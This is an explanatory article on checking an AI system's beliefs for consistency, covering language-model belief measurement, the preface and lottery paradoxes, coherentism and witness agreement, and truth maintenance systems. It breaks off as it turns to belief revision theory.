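# Checking an AI system's beliefs for consistency as a way to make it factually reliable

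## Beliefs, contradictions and the idea of checking them

In artificial intelligence, consistency checking means searching the statements that a system treats as true for groups that cannot all be true, and changing something when such a group turns up. Researchers have built these checks since the 1970s, at first for collections of facts and rules that people typed in, and more recently for language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The checks are meant to make a system factually reliable, because if it treats two contradictory statements as true, at least one of them is false, and a program can detect this without any knowledge of the subject.

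*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a language model that answered that a swallow is not a fish, but answered "yes" when asked whether a swallow has gills. These two answers do not contradict each other on their own, since an animal can have gills without being a fish (crabs do). They conflict only when combined with a third statement, such as "if X has gills, X is a fish".

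A *belief* is a statement the system treats as true, so this model has one belief about fish and one about gills. Its *belief set* is everything it accepts at a given time, with a confidence attached where it has one. The statement that connects the two beliefs is a *rule*, which many papers call a "constraint". Statements *entail* another statement if their truth guarantees its truth. Here, the rule and the belief about gills together entail that a swallow is a fish. A set of statements is *consistent* if all of them could be true at once, which is not the case for the two beliefs and the rule.

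*Factual accuracy* is the share of a system's beliefs or answers that match the facts, measured against labels that come from outside the system. The swallow example shows how it can differ from consistency. A *repair* is any change that removes the conflict, and here there are three: the system can stop believing that a swallow has gills, decide that a swallow is a fish, or drop the rule. All three restore consistency, but only the first leaves the system right about swallows.

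Consistency also comes in degrees. Of the rules whose if-part the system believes, Kassner and colleagues report the share whose then-part it also believes. A system that believes hardly anything triggers hardly any rules, so a high score can mean little.

### Three meanings of the word

*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition of "consistency". Some of the definitions in use contradict each other. Three meanings matter for checking facts.

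*Self-consistency* means giving the same answer whenever the same question is asked, even in different words. A model should give the same answer to "Are eagles birds?" and "Is an eagle a type of bird?", and to the first question asked twice. Researchers test this by repeating or paraphrasing questions, without needing any rules about the world.

Checking for contradictions between *different* claims requires more, because a person or a program has to supply rules that connect the claims, such as a rule linking fish with gills. Four of the seven cases below involve this kind of check: the knowledge bases that check themselves, the two designs that attach a solver to a language model (people supply the rules in one, and the model supplies them in the other), and the search for contradictions in Wikipedia.

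*Probabilistic coherence* means that the probabilities someone assigns obey the axioms of probability. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who puts the chance of rain at 90% and the chance of no rain at 60%, which is incoherent because the two must add up to 100%. Checks on forecasts rely on this requirement, as does contrast-consistent search, which looks for truth inside a model without labels. Internal coherence maximization has the same aim as contrast-consistent search but looks for answers that support one another.

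A system can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 short logic questions, each with four reformulations. Some changed only the wording, by putting a sentence into the passive voice. Others changed the logical form, for instance by replacing "if it is raining, the ground is wet" with its contrapositive, "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining", which is true in exactly the same cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly and held up on 98.7% of the passive versions, but on only 72.4% of the contrapositives. It got all five versions right for 60.3% of the questions. This last score, called "family consistency", requires correctness as well as consistency, since a model that was wrong in the same way on all five versions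 would also fail.

Setting reasoning to high raised GPT-5.4-mini's score to 85.4% but left the larger GPT-5.4 at 86.6%. GPT-5.4 improved greatly on stacked negations but did far worse on questions about "all" and "some", where it wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250. OpenAI's o4-mini, an older model built for reasoning, reached 96.9%. Gu and Chen ran these tests in April 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

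### The loop, and the hope behind it

Most proposals for putting consistency to work amount to a loop of four steps.

1. Record the beliefs. The system answers questions, and a program writes down each answer with its confidence.
2. Find the conflicts. The program holds the record against the rules and lists the groups of statements that cannot stand together.
3. Choose a repair. Something has to give way, usually whatever the system held with the least confidence. If the model was surer that a swallow is not a fish than that it has gills, the gills go.
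4. Store the result. Later answers draw on the corrected record, and the loop starts again as new questions arrive.

The last step can improve new answers as well as old ones. When Kassner and colleagues put the reminder that swallows are not fish before the question about gills, their model answered "no".

They kept the corrected record outside the model and left the model itself unchanged. The obvious alternative is to change the model's parameters, but early attempts had unwanted side effects. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) edited small language models to flip one answer at a time and checked which other answers changed. They found no clear reason why some beliefs were connected and others were not. In one collection of 8,642 statements, the most damaging 5% of edits each turned at least 2,752 correct answers into wrong ones.

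Consistency checking is attractive because it needs no answer key. Labels cost money, and they do not exist for questions about the future or at the edge of what anyone knows. If false beliefs tend to contradict true ones, a program can find errors by looking for contradictions among the model's own beliefs. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) makes a more modest claim, that because it is hard to determine directly whether a model really "knows" a fact, disagreement between its answers to reworded questions can serve as a practical signal.

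Hase and colleagues measured how often a model gives the same answer when a question is paraphrased. On a set of questions drawn from Wikipedia, it did so 91.8% of the time when its original answer was right and 61.4% of the time when it was wrong. An answer that changes is therefore more likely to be wrong than one that doesn't. But most of the wrong answers stayed the same, and comparing answers will not expose those. A false answer that a model gives consistently is usually called a *systematic error*. On a harder set, built from the database Wikidata, even right answers stayed the same only 37.2% of the time, against 24.6% for wrong ones. A consistency check is little use there, because it would flag most of the correct answers.

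### What counts as a belief of a language model

Unlike a database, a language model has no list of what it holds true, only billions of numerical parameters. The first step of the loop therefore needs a convention for deciding what the model believes. The usual convention is that a model believes p if it answers "yes" when asked whether p is true.

Hofweber and colleagues turn this into a measure of confidence. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Take the question "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing ("yes", "indeed") and call the sum A; do the same for all the ways of disagreeing and call it D. The model's credence in p, its degree of belief, is then

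credence(p) = A / (A + D).

Dividing by A + D excludes replies that neither agree nor disagree, such as a statement that the model cannot discuss the matter. If 60% of the probability goes to agreement, 20% to disagreement and 20% to evasion, the credence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%.

This definition doesn't require the credences in p and not-p to add up to 1, because they come from two separate questions. Hofweber and colleagues leave this open on purpose, and a consistency check depends on it. Some other definitions require beliefs to be stable. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says a model believes P if it "consistently outputs P" or similar text when asked directly. By that definition, a model that answers "yes" to one wording and "no" to the next has no belief on the matter, so there is nothing to repair. The weakness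 of Hofweber and colleagues' definition is that it covers what they call revealed belief, so it fails for a model that can lie.

One question may not be enough to measure a belief. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave a range of models 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in three fields: whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, who the werewolf is in a party game of hidden roles, and how a social science experiment turned out. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder then inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of its responses and tried to predict the rest from that number.

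For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were much less accurate for weak models. In the best models, a single plain request for a probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of the full set of answers, so a belief record for these models could be filled with fewer queries.

When two of the models were allowed to reason before answering, about half of the variation in the probabilities they gave for the same case depended on which line of reasoning they happened to produce first. The recorded probability therefore partly reflects one particular run of the model.

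### Whether the name is deserved

Hase and colleagues defend the word "belief" as useful, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that one may as well speak of a raccoon's beliefs because any technical substitute would explain the same things. They treat the properties of belief as matters of degree, and they measured several of them in models of about 100 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. Answers to paraphrases agreed 69.5% of the time on one dataset and 25.8% on another. The models looked better on entailment. When one correctly accepted a statement such as "a viper is a vertebrate", it was right about consequences such as "a viper has a brain" 85.6% of the time.

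The models did badly on the contrapositive test. A model that says a viper has no brain should also say that it is not a vertebrate, but the models did so in only 16.5% of such cases. Both results would make sense if the models had mostly learned the two facts separately. Gu and Chen's figures of 72% and above for contrapositives suggest that newer models do better, though their test is easier because it states the rule in the question.

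Hofweber and colleagues ask why a language model should be consistent at all. They argue that a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. A model that has only been through pretraining is held to a different standard, which is to capture the text it learned from. That text is full of contradictions, so the model can meet this standard while reproducing them. They call such a model arational, like a toaster, rather than irrational. Further training that rewards truthful answers makes truth part of the purpose of the model's states. Since contradictory beliefs cannot all be true, the norm of consistency then applies.

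They admit a weakness in this, which is that human raters reward what they believe is true, so the link to truth depends on the raters' opinions. They also find test results difficult to interpret, because a contradiction in a model with both kinds of training may be a failure of rationality or a faithful copy of its sources, and with present models it is hard to tell which.

The philosophers Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible that models have credences, but see a real possibility that the experimental methods fail to measure them. Smolin and Wilder's results partly answer this worry, because a number that predicts a model's bets and decisions must track something about the model, though not necessarily a mental state. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief*, proposes the term "belief*" for the pattern of behaviour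 without any commitment about consciousness, and Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-beliefs".

A consistency check needs only the thinner notion of belief, because two outputs that contradict each other cannot both be true, whatever produced them. The check does need answers to be fairly stable, since a record of them is of little use if they soon change. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of five well-established claims, using appeals to friendship and general doubts about knowledge but no evidence against the claims themselves. In some conversations, models gave up even 2 + 2 = 4, though some newer models held out longer. The study does not establish how common such conversations are.

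Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measure how stable a language model's beliefs are. Suppose a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. The Oslo belief is more fragile, although the two look equally strong in isolation. To define the stability of a belief P, Dies and colleagues consider the other statements that the model does not reject. Stability is the fraction of these statements that leave P's probability above the threshold for belief when the model takes them as given. They estimate the probabilities with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity.

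Across 12 models, the strength of a belief alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability. At most 0.21% of the measured pairs of statements met all the conditions for exact probabilistic coherence, but the typical pair needed only a small correction, between 1.5 and 6.2 percentage points per probability depending on the subject. Less stable beliefs moved more when a simulated user disagreed in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, although the effect was clearly distinguishable from zero in only 11 of them.

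These findings support treating belief in language models as a matter of degree, as Hase and colleagues did in 2021. They do not justify treating a stable belief as true. Dies and colleagues point out that a false judgement that resisted all counterevidence would count as highly stable.

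## What consistency can and cannot show about truth

True beliefs are always consistent with one another, because they are all true of the same world. An inconsistent set of beliefs must therefore contain at least one falsehood. Consistency does not show that beliefs are true, however, since a consistent set can consist entirely of falsehoods.

There are eight ways to mark these three statements as true or false: "swallows are birds", "swallows are fish" and "swallows have gills". The rules "no bird is a fish" and "anything with gills is a fish" exclude four of the eight, and only one of the remaining four is correct. Another marks the first statement false and the other two true. All three answers are wrong, but a check that uses these rules would pass them.

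A contradiction also doesn't show where the mistake is. If five beliefs conflict but no four of them do, at least one is false. It could be any of the five, and there could be more than one. The rule may also be wrong, as the one about gills is for crabs.

### What a repair gains

Suppose a system asserts that a museum is open on Mondays and also that it is closed on Mondays. Exactly one of these claims is true. Suppose too that claims of the first kind are right 90% of the time, that claims of the second kind are right 60% of the time, and that errors in one are independent of errors in the other. Two cases fit the contradiction:

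- the first claim is right and the second wrong, with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36;
- the first claim is wrong and the second right, with probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06.

Together they come to 0.42, so the first claim is true with probability 0.36 / 0.42, or about 0.86.

Before the repair, the system labels both claims true, and exactly one of those labels is correct. If it keeps the first claim and relabels the second as false, both labels are right with probability 0.86 and both are wrong otherwise. The expected number of correct labels rises from 1 to about 1.71.

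If the system is more confident in the less reliable claim, it keeps that claim, and the expected number of correct labels falls to about 0.29. Its beliefs are still just as consistent as if it had kept the more reliable one. Choosing between the claims by coin toss would give an expected number of 1. The gain in accuracy therefore comes entirely from knowing which claim is more reliable, and the contradiction only shows where to apply that knowledge. The gain is small when the two reliabilities are close. For example, if they are 0.9 and 0.85, keeping the more reliable claim gives about 1.23 correct labels on average.

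### Beliefs that are nearly all true and still inconsistent

A larger set of beliefs can be inconsistent and still be very accurate. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, described an author who believes every statement in a new book. Because readers have found mistakes in the author's earlier books, the author also believes that at least one statement in this one is false, and says so in the preface. Each belief is reasonable, but they cannot all be true.

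Suppose the book makes 1,000 statements, each independently 99% likely to be true. The author should expect about ten errors, and the probability that every statement is true is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. The preface's claim that the book contains at least one error is therefore about 99.996% likely to be true. That claim is better supported than any statement in the body of the book, yet adding it makes the set inconsistent.

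High confidence in each of many claims does not guarantee high confidence that they are all true, though the exact figure depends on whether the claims are independent. Easwaran (2015) points out in *Dr. Truthlove* that if two claims are each held with confidence 0.99, the confidence that both are true must be at least 0.98, and with three claims this minimum falls to 0.97. With 100 such claims, the axioms of probability allow any confidence from 0 to 0.99 that all of them are true.

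The lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg published in 1961, has the same structure but doesn't rely on past mistakes. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so it seems reasonable to believe of each one that it will lose. It is also certain that some ticket will win. These 1,001 beliefs are inconsistent, although exactly 1,000 of them are true.

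Repairing this set does more harm than good. A program can make it consistent by giving up the belief that ticket 417 will lose. But if every other ticket loses and one ticket wins, then ticket 417 must win, so the remaining beliefs entail a conclusion with a probability of 0.1%. The program could instead give up the belief that some ticket wins, but that is the only belief in the set that was certain.

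### Whether a rational believer must be consistent

Philosophers disagree about what follows from these cases. Makinson suggested in 1965 that a set of beliefs can fail to be rational even when each belief in it is rational, so the author has to change something. He called this implication "perhaps unwelcome". In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, Makinson (2012) accepted that inconsistent beliefs can be rational.

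Kyburg, and later Richard Foley and David Christensen, deny that believing each of many claims commits someone to believing that all of them are true, so an author may believe every statement in their book without believing that the book is free of error. Niko Kolodny goes further and holds that there is no reason to be consistent. As Daoust summarises Kolodny's position, what matters is acquiring true beliefs and avoiding false ones.

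Defenders of consistency can point out that arguments work by combining premises, so someone who accepts each premise but not the combination can reject the conclusion of any long argument. One common defence is to deny that anyone should believe outright that a given lottery ticket will lose, rather than that it very probably will. Jacquette, in *Logic of the Preface Paradox*, instead adds an index to each of the preface writer's two claims so that they no longer contradict each other. Pollock, in *Justification and Defeat*, argued that the lottery and the preface need different treatment, and equipped an automated reasoning program called OSCAR with an algorithm that distinguishes them.

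In *Round Table on Coherence (Part I)*, Fitelson objects that attempts to preserve full consistency tend to have implausible consequences for what counts as good evidence. If a 99.9% chance is not enough to support a belief about a lottery ticket, it is hard to say why weaker evidence supports so many everyday beliefs. Fitelson still wants some requirement on beliefs, and he and Easwaran worked out one that is weaker than full consistency.

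Their approach scores a set of beliefs. Each true belief adds R points, each false one subtracts W points, and suspending judgement on a claim adds nothing. A set is defective if some other set would score at least as well however the facts turned out, and better in at least one case. Easwaran notes that this test can show that a set is defective but not how to repair it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) works out what the scoring implies for contradictions among different numbers of claims. Suppose a true belief gains R points and a false one loses W, where W is greater than R. Someone who believes two incompatible claims scores at most R − W, which is negative, so they are certain to do better by suspending judgement on both, which scores zero. With n claims that cannot all be true, the best score is (n − 1)R − W, which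 is negative whenever n is smaller than (R + W)/R.

If W is nine times R, for example, that limit is 10, so believing every claim in an inconsistent group of nine or fewer is certain to score worse than believing none of them. The lottery involves far more claims than that, and believing that each ticket will lose scores 999R − 9R, or 990R, whichever ticket wins. With these values, a claim is worth believing when its probability exceeds W/(R + W), here 0.9, and the probability that any given ticket will lose is well above that.

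This account suits the goal of factual reliability better than a demand for complete consistency, because a few false beliefs among many lower accuracy only slightly. Under this account, one should act on contradictions between a few claims but tolerate an inconsistency that exists only across hundreds of well-supported ones. A stricter result holds for probabilities and matters for checking forecasts. If a set of probabilities breaks the probability axioms, some other set would have scored better whatever happened.

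### Agreement as evidence

So far consistency has meant the absence of conflict. Many people would say that a stronger relation, mutual support among beliefs, is a sign of truth. Philosophers call this support *coherence*, and coherentists hold that it is what justifies beliefs. *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Erik Olsson's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of three claims about a robbery suspect: John was at the scene, he owns the type of gun the robber used, and he deposited a large sum the next day. None follows from the others, but any two make the third more likely.

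The traditional objection is that coherence concerns only how beliefs relate to each other, so it is unclear how it could indicate anything about the outside world. For any coherent system of beliefs, there could be an equally coherent one that contradicts it.

In 1946, C. I. Lewis gave the classic answer to how agreement can be evidence of truth. In his example, several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story. None of them alone deserves much trust, but they could have told so many different false stories that they would be very unlikely to all tell the same one by chance. Lewis added that each report must have some credibility of its own. The events in a novel fit together in great detail, but this is no evidence that they happened.

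Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that Lewis's own example shows that witnesses need no such credibility. He argued that if the witnesses really are independent, enough agreement will establish what they say even if all of them are known liars.

Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* describes a crime with ten equally likely suspects, one of whom is Smith. If each witness names the culprit 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine suspects at random, the chance that a given witness names Smith when he is innocent is 0.7 / 9, or about 0.078.

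Two independent witnesses both name Smith with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if he is guilty and about 0.078 × 0.078 = 0.006 if he is not. Weighting these by the starting probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 gives 0.009 and about 0.0054. Once both have named him, the probability that Smith did it is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0054), or about 0.62. The table shows what happens when the witnesses change.

| Witnesses who name Smith | Probability that Smith did it |
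|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| One, right 30% of the time | 0.30 |
| Two, each right 30% of the time, independent | 0.62 |
| Three, each right 30% of the time, independent | 0.86 |
| Two, where the second copies the first half the time | 0.34 |
| Two, where the second always copies the first | 0.30 |
| Twenty, each right 10% of the time, independent | 0.10 |
| Two, each right 5% of the time, independent | 0.02 |

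The pattern follows from Bayes's theorem. Let A be the claim that Smith did it, and let E1 and E2 be the two reports that name him. In terms of odds, which are the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation,

odds after both reports = odds before × [P(E1 | A) / P(E1 | not A)] × [P(E2 | E1, A) / P(E2 | E1, not A)].

The bracket with E1 compares how likely the first report is if Smith is guilty and if he is innocent. It exceeds 1 only if the first witness has some individual credibility. If that witness names suspects at random, it equals 1 and the report doesn't change the probability that Smith is guilty. The bracket with E2 makes the same comparison for the second report, given that the first witness has already named Smith. It exceeds 1 only if the second witness is more likely to agree when Smith is guilty than when he is innocent. A witness who always copies agrees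 in both cases, so the bracket equals 1. With partial copying, agreement is still evidence of guilt, but it is weak, as the figure of 0.34 shows.

Lewis was therefore right about independent witnesses. If each report alone does not change the probability of A, both brackets equal 1, and so would the brackets for any further reports. Twenty agreeing witnesses without credibility would leave the probability for Smith at 0.10.

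BonJour's intuition has some basis. With ten suspects, two witnesses who are each wrong 70% of the time can still make Smith the likely culprit if they both name him, because being right 30% of the time is three times better than chance. Roche discusses another source of the intuition. People imagine witnesses who are as likely to be truth-tellers as liars, and assume that they have no credibility. But such a witness is right half the time, which is five times better than chance, and if two of them name Smith, the probability that he did it rises to 0.90. A witness with no credibility would have to be nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller. Roche thinks it is unfair to test coherentism with such witnesses, and proposes testing it with believers whose reliability is unknown.

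For agreement to support an answer, false answers also have to be spread across different alternatives. Suppose that when Jones is innocent, every mistaken witness names him, perhaps because everyone in town suspects him. Two independent witnesses who are each right 30% of the time now both name Jones with probability 0.09 if he is guilty and 0.49 if he is innocent. Their agreement lowers the probability of his guilt from 0.10 to 0.02. The witnesses are as accurate overall as before, but a report that names Jones no longer supports his guilt.

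### Whether more coherence means more truth

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that a more coherent set of beliefs is not necessarily more likely to be true. Adding a claim that explains the others makes a set more coherent, but the added claim could itself be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on coherentism gives an example. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" fit together badly, and adding "Tweety is a penguin" makes sense of both. Yet all three claims cannot be more likely to be true together than the first two alone.

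This argument leaves out the evidence for the added claim. Suppose Tweety has a 1% chance of being a penguin, a 1% chance of being another flightless bird, a 48% chance of being a bird that flies, and a 50% chance of being a flightless animal of another kind. Three independent sources each assert a different one of the three claims, and each would do so with probability 0.8 if its claim were true and 0.2 if it were false. After the reports that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety cannot fly, the probability that both claims are true is about 7.5%. After the third report, that Tweety is a penguin, the probability that all three are true is about 13.6%. The larger set is both more coherent and more probable. Luc Bovens and Olsson showed in 2002 that this can happen.

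Merricks (1995) replied differently in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, arguing that the goal is to have true beliefs, not a belief system without a single falsehood. The preface paradox is a good reason to agree, since almost no large set of beliefs would be entirely true.

Later results are harder to answer. Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) and Olsson (2005) showed that no measure of coherence that depends only on the probabilities of the claims themselves always gives a higher score to the set of claims that is more likely to be true. This holds even when the sources are independent, individually credible and equally reliable. Philosophers had proposed several such measures. One divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. Another divides the probability that all are true by what it would be if the claims were independent. If one pair of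 witnesses both name John and another pair both say "John, Paul or Mary", the first measure gives the two pairs the same score, while the second gives the pair who name John a higher one. The result covers both measures, so choosing between them doesn't solve the problem.

An example with two sets of three claims illustrates the idea behind Bovens and Hartmann's proof. Before any reports come in, each set has a 10% probability that all three of its claims are true.

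- In set S there is a 30% chance that exactly one claim is false and a 60% chance that all three are.
- In set T there is a 20% chance that exactly one claim is false and a 70% chance that exactly two are.

Three independent sources now assert the three claims of each set. If each source is ten times as likely to assert a claim when it is true as when it is false, the probability that the whole set is true is 77% for S and 79% for T. If each source is only twice as likely to do so, the probabilities are 31% for S and 27% for T. The order reverses even though the claims are the same. A measure based only on the claims ranks S and T the same way in both cases, so its ranking is wrong in at least one of them.

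Olsson's proof uses two witnesses who make the same claim, and varies how probable the claim was beforehand. Agreement on an improbable claim gives more reason to trust the witnesses, but the claim also starts with a lower probability. Which effect is larger depends on how likely the witnesses were to be reliable before they agreed.

These theorems rule out a guarantee that the more coherent set of beliefs is the more probable one, but coherence can still be a useful guide in most cases. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, almost all the established coherence measures gave the higher score to the more probable set more often than not. Anyone who chooses among belief sets by coherence alone should still expect to be wrong some of the time, even when the sources are credible and independent.

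### Huemer's reply

Michael Huemer published one of the first proofs against BonJour in 1997 and later changed his mind about what it established. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011), he argues that coherentists need not accept the strict definition of independence, under which one witness's report doesn't affect what the other is likely to say once the facts are fixed. They need only the weaker condition that the second witness is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false, which is equivalent to the bracket with E2 exceeding 1. Witnesses can then support a claim jointly even if neither does so alone.

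Suppose a claim is 50% likely to be true, and each of two witnesses asserts it half the time, whether or not it is true. Both assert it with probability 0.3 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. A single report leaves the claim's probability at 0.5, but two reports raise it to 0.6. Oddly, as Huemer noticed, the probability also rises to 0.6 if neither witness asserts the claim.

To avoid this, Huemer redefines a worthless report as one that leaves the probability of the claim unchanged when the other witness does *not* assert it. With that change, the coherentist's commitments are compatible with probability theory, and the other witness's silence no longer has to count in favour of the claim. But a report that is worthless if the other witness stays silent and valuable if the other agrees has some value on average. The first report therefore raises the probability before anyone has heard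 from the second witness, which is the individual credibility that Lewis required. Huemer shows that coherentism can be stated without contradiction, but still does not find it plausible.

He also rejects the assumption that coherence depends only on what the reports say. Two witnesses who independently assert something provide more evidence than one witness who says it twice, even though the content is the same. If coherence also depends on where the reports come from, the impossibility theorems no longer apply. In *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (2021), Ted Poston questions the theorems' scope by examining them with a model of coherence based on explanation instead of probability. In *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2013), Conal Duddy also questions their scope, showing that they do not apply when testimonies also agree on incidental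 details.

None of these replies helps someone who has only a list of claims that fit together. Huemer's reply requires knowing how the sources depend on one another, and Duddy's requires further details on which the sources could have differed.

### Several answers from one model

A language model that answers the same question ten times is more like Huemer's single witness than like ten people. Its answers can vary because the program usually picks each word partly at random. But they all come from the same parameters, so a misconception learned in training affects every answer.

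Suppose each question has ten possible answers. On 60% of questions, the model always gives the right answer. On another 20%, it always gives the same wrong answer because of a misconception. On the remaining 20%, it picks an answer at random. A single answer is right with probability 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.62.

If two answers agree, this probability rises to about 0.73. Further agreement rules out guessing almost completely, and the probability approaches 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. It cannot exceed that limit, because repetition cannot separate knowledge from misconception. Treating the answers as independent, each with a 62% chance of being right, would give a probability of 0.96 after two agreed.

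Disagreement is more informative than agreement in this example. If two answers differ, the model must have been guessing, so confidence in each answer falls from 0.62 to 0.10. Agreement raises confidence to at most 0.75. These proportions are only an illustration, and experiments are needed to measure how often real models give stable false answers.

The same two conditions apply when the answers concern different but connected claims. Individual credibility depends on the subject, since a model can be well above chance on geography but below chance on questions where most of its training text repeats a popular mistake. Chance is 50% on yes-or-no questions, so when two independent answers that are each right 30% of the time support the same conclusion, their agreement makes that conclusion less likely to be true.

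Independence fails most obviously within one conversation. After a model writes that a scientist was born in Vienna, the next sentence is generated from text that includes that claim, and the model may add an Austrian school because it fits. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, call language models "coherence engines" because, in their view, training rewards plausible continuations, and a model that lacks information fills the gap with fiction that fits. They were disputing OpenAI's claim that false answers come mainly from tests that reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Their conclusion that a model cannot hold back an answer without outside help is too strong, since current models do sometimes say that they don't know. But to the extent that a model adapts each statement to the previous one, the two would fit whether or not the first was true, so their consistency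 is not evidence for either.

Asking in separate conversations prevents this kind of copying, but the answers still come from the same parameters. A different model has different parameters, but if it learned from much the same text, it may have picked up the same mistake. A source that does not depend on that text, such as a measurement or an original record, is closer to independent evidence.

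## Knowledge bases that check themselves: truth maintenance, Cyc and NELL

A contradiction alone does not show which belief is false, but a program can narrow the search if it has recorded why it holds each belief. In 1979 Jon Doyle published a design for a program that keeps such records, which he called a *truth maintenance system*, or TMS. It works alongside a second program, the problem solver, which contains the rules about the subject and draws conclusions. The problem solver sends the TMS each conclusion along with the beliefs it was drawn from, and the TMS stores them together as a *justification*.

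### Tracing a contradiction to its source

Suppose a program collects facts about a bridge. It has a guidebook that gives 1890 as the year the bridge opened, and a photograph, dated 1885 on the back, of a cart crossing the bridge. It forms five beliefs from these sources.

| Belief | Justification | Assumptions behind it |
|---|---|---|
| The guidebook is reliable | No evidence against it | Guidebook |
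| The date on the photograph is right | No evidence against it | Photograph |
| The bridge opened in 1890 | The guidebook gives this date and is reliable | Guidebook |
| The bridge was in use in 1885 | The photograph shows a cart on it and the date is right | Photograph |
| The bridge came into use before 1900 | It opened in 1890; separately, it was in use in 1885 | Guidebook alone, or photograph alone |

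The beliefs about the guidebook and the photograph are *assumptions*, which in Doyle's system are beliefs that the program holds because it has no evidence against them.

1. The TMS marks a belief "in" if at least one of its justifications holds, and "out" if none does. "Out" means only that the program does not believe the statement, not that it believes the opposite. All five beliefs start "in".
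2. The problem solver has a rule that nobody can use a bridge before it opens, so it reports a conflict between "opened in 1890" and "in use in 1885".
3. The TMS follows the justifications back from these two beliefs until it reaches assumptions. It arrives at the guidebook and the photograph.
4. It picks one of them, say the guidebook, and adds a justification for the opposite: the guidebook is unreliable, because the date on the photograph is right.
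5. It updates the marks. "Opened in 1890" goes out along with the guidebook, as would anything else that depended on that date, such as a belief that the bridge turned 100 in 1990. "Came into use before 1900" stays in, because the photograph supports it too.

If someone later finds that the date on the photograph is wrong, the reason for rejecting the guidebook no longer holds. The TMS then restores belief in the guidebook and the 1890 date, and the problem solver does not have to derive anything again.

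Doyle's system also rules out circular support. If two beliefs support only each other, it accepts neither, however well they fit together. In this respect it is the opposite of coherentism, because every belief must ultimately depend on something other than its agreement with other beliefs.

But none of these five steps establishes which source is right, so the program may have given up the correct year. Doyle (1983) later called "reason maintenance" a "less deceptive name" for these systems. It is the better name because they maintain the link between beliefs and reasons.

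### Keeping every consistent set at once

Doyle's system works with one consistent set of beliefs at a time. In *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986), de Kleer objected that this discards too much. If two assumptions conflict, the conflict invalidates only conclusions that rest on both. Conclusions from either one alone may still be useful, and often the goal is to compare them.

De Kleer's version gives each belief a *label*, which lists the smallest sets of assumptions that suffice to derive it. The right-hand column of the table shows these labels for the bridge. When the problem solver reports the conflict, the program records the pair {guidebook, photograph} as a *nogood*, a set of assumptions that cannot all hold. It then removes from every label any set that contains this pair, without having to withdraw either assumption.

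The program now keeps two consistent sets of beliefs, one based on the guidebook and one on the photograph. It drops only the conclusions that depend on both sources, such as the absurd one that the photograph shows the bridge five years before it opened. Both sets include the belief that the bridge came into use before 1900, so a user can rely on that belief without choosing between the sources, as long as at least one of them is right.

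De Kleer wanted this to find faults in electronic circuits. His earlier program LOCAL assumed that every component was working, predicted voltages from those assumptions and compared the predictions with measurements. Suppose one wrong prediction depended on components 1 and 2, and another on components 2 and 3. If only one component is faulty, it must be component 2. If several may be faulty, 1 and 3 could both have failed instead. Overlapping contradictions can therefore locate an error that a single contradiction cannot. This works here because the measurements come from the circuit itself and people wrote accurate models of how each component behaves. A set of beliefs with no such outside check has no measurements to compare its predictions with.

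The stored reasons also save work. De Kleer gives a puzzle with three unknowns, each either 0 or 1, where every value requires a long calculation. Trying all eight combinations in full takes 24 calculations. A program that backs up to its most recent choice after each contradiction needs 14, and one that stores and reuses its results needs six.

Designers had insisted on consistency partly because, in classical logic, a contradiction entails every statement. A program could therefore derive any claim about the moon from a single conflict about a bridge. De Kleer replied that few problem solvers would actually draw such conclusions if a contradiction were left in place, and that the labels show exactly which beliefs it affects. His database as a whole therefore did not need to be consistent.

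### Why logic does not choose the repair

De Kleer's program can postpone the choice between the guidebook and the photograph, but anyone who needs the year the bridge opened has to choose. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who devised the preface paradox, worked out how much of that choice can be settled by logic. Their theory became the standard theory of belief revision.

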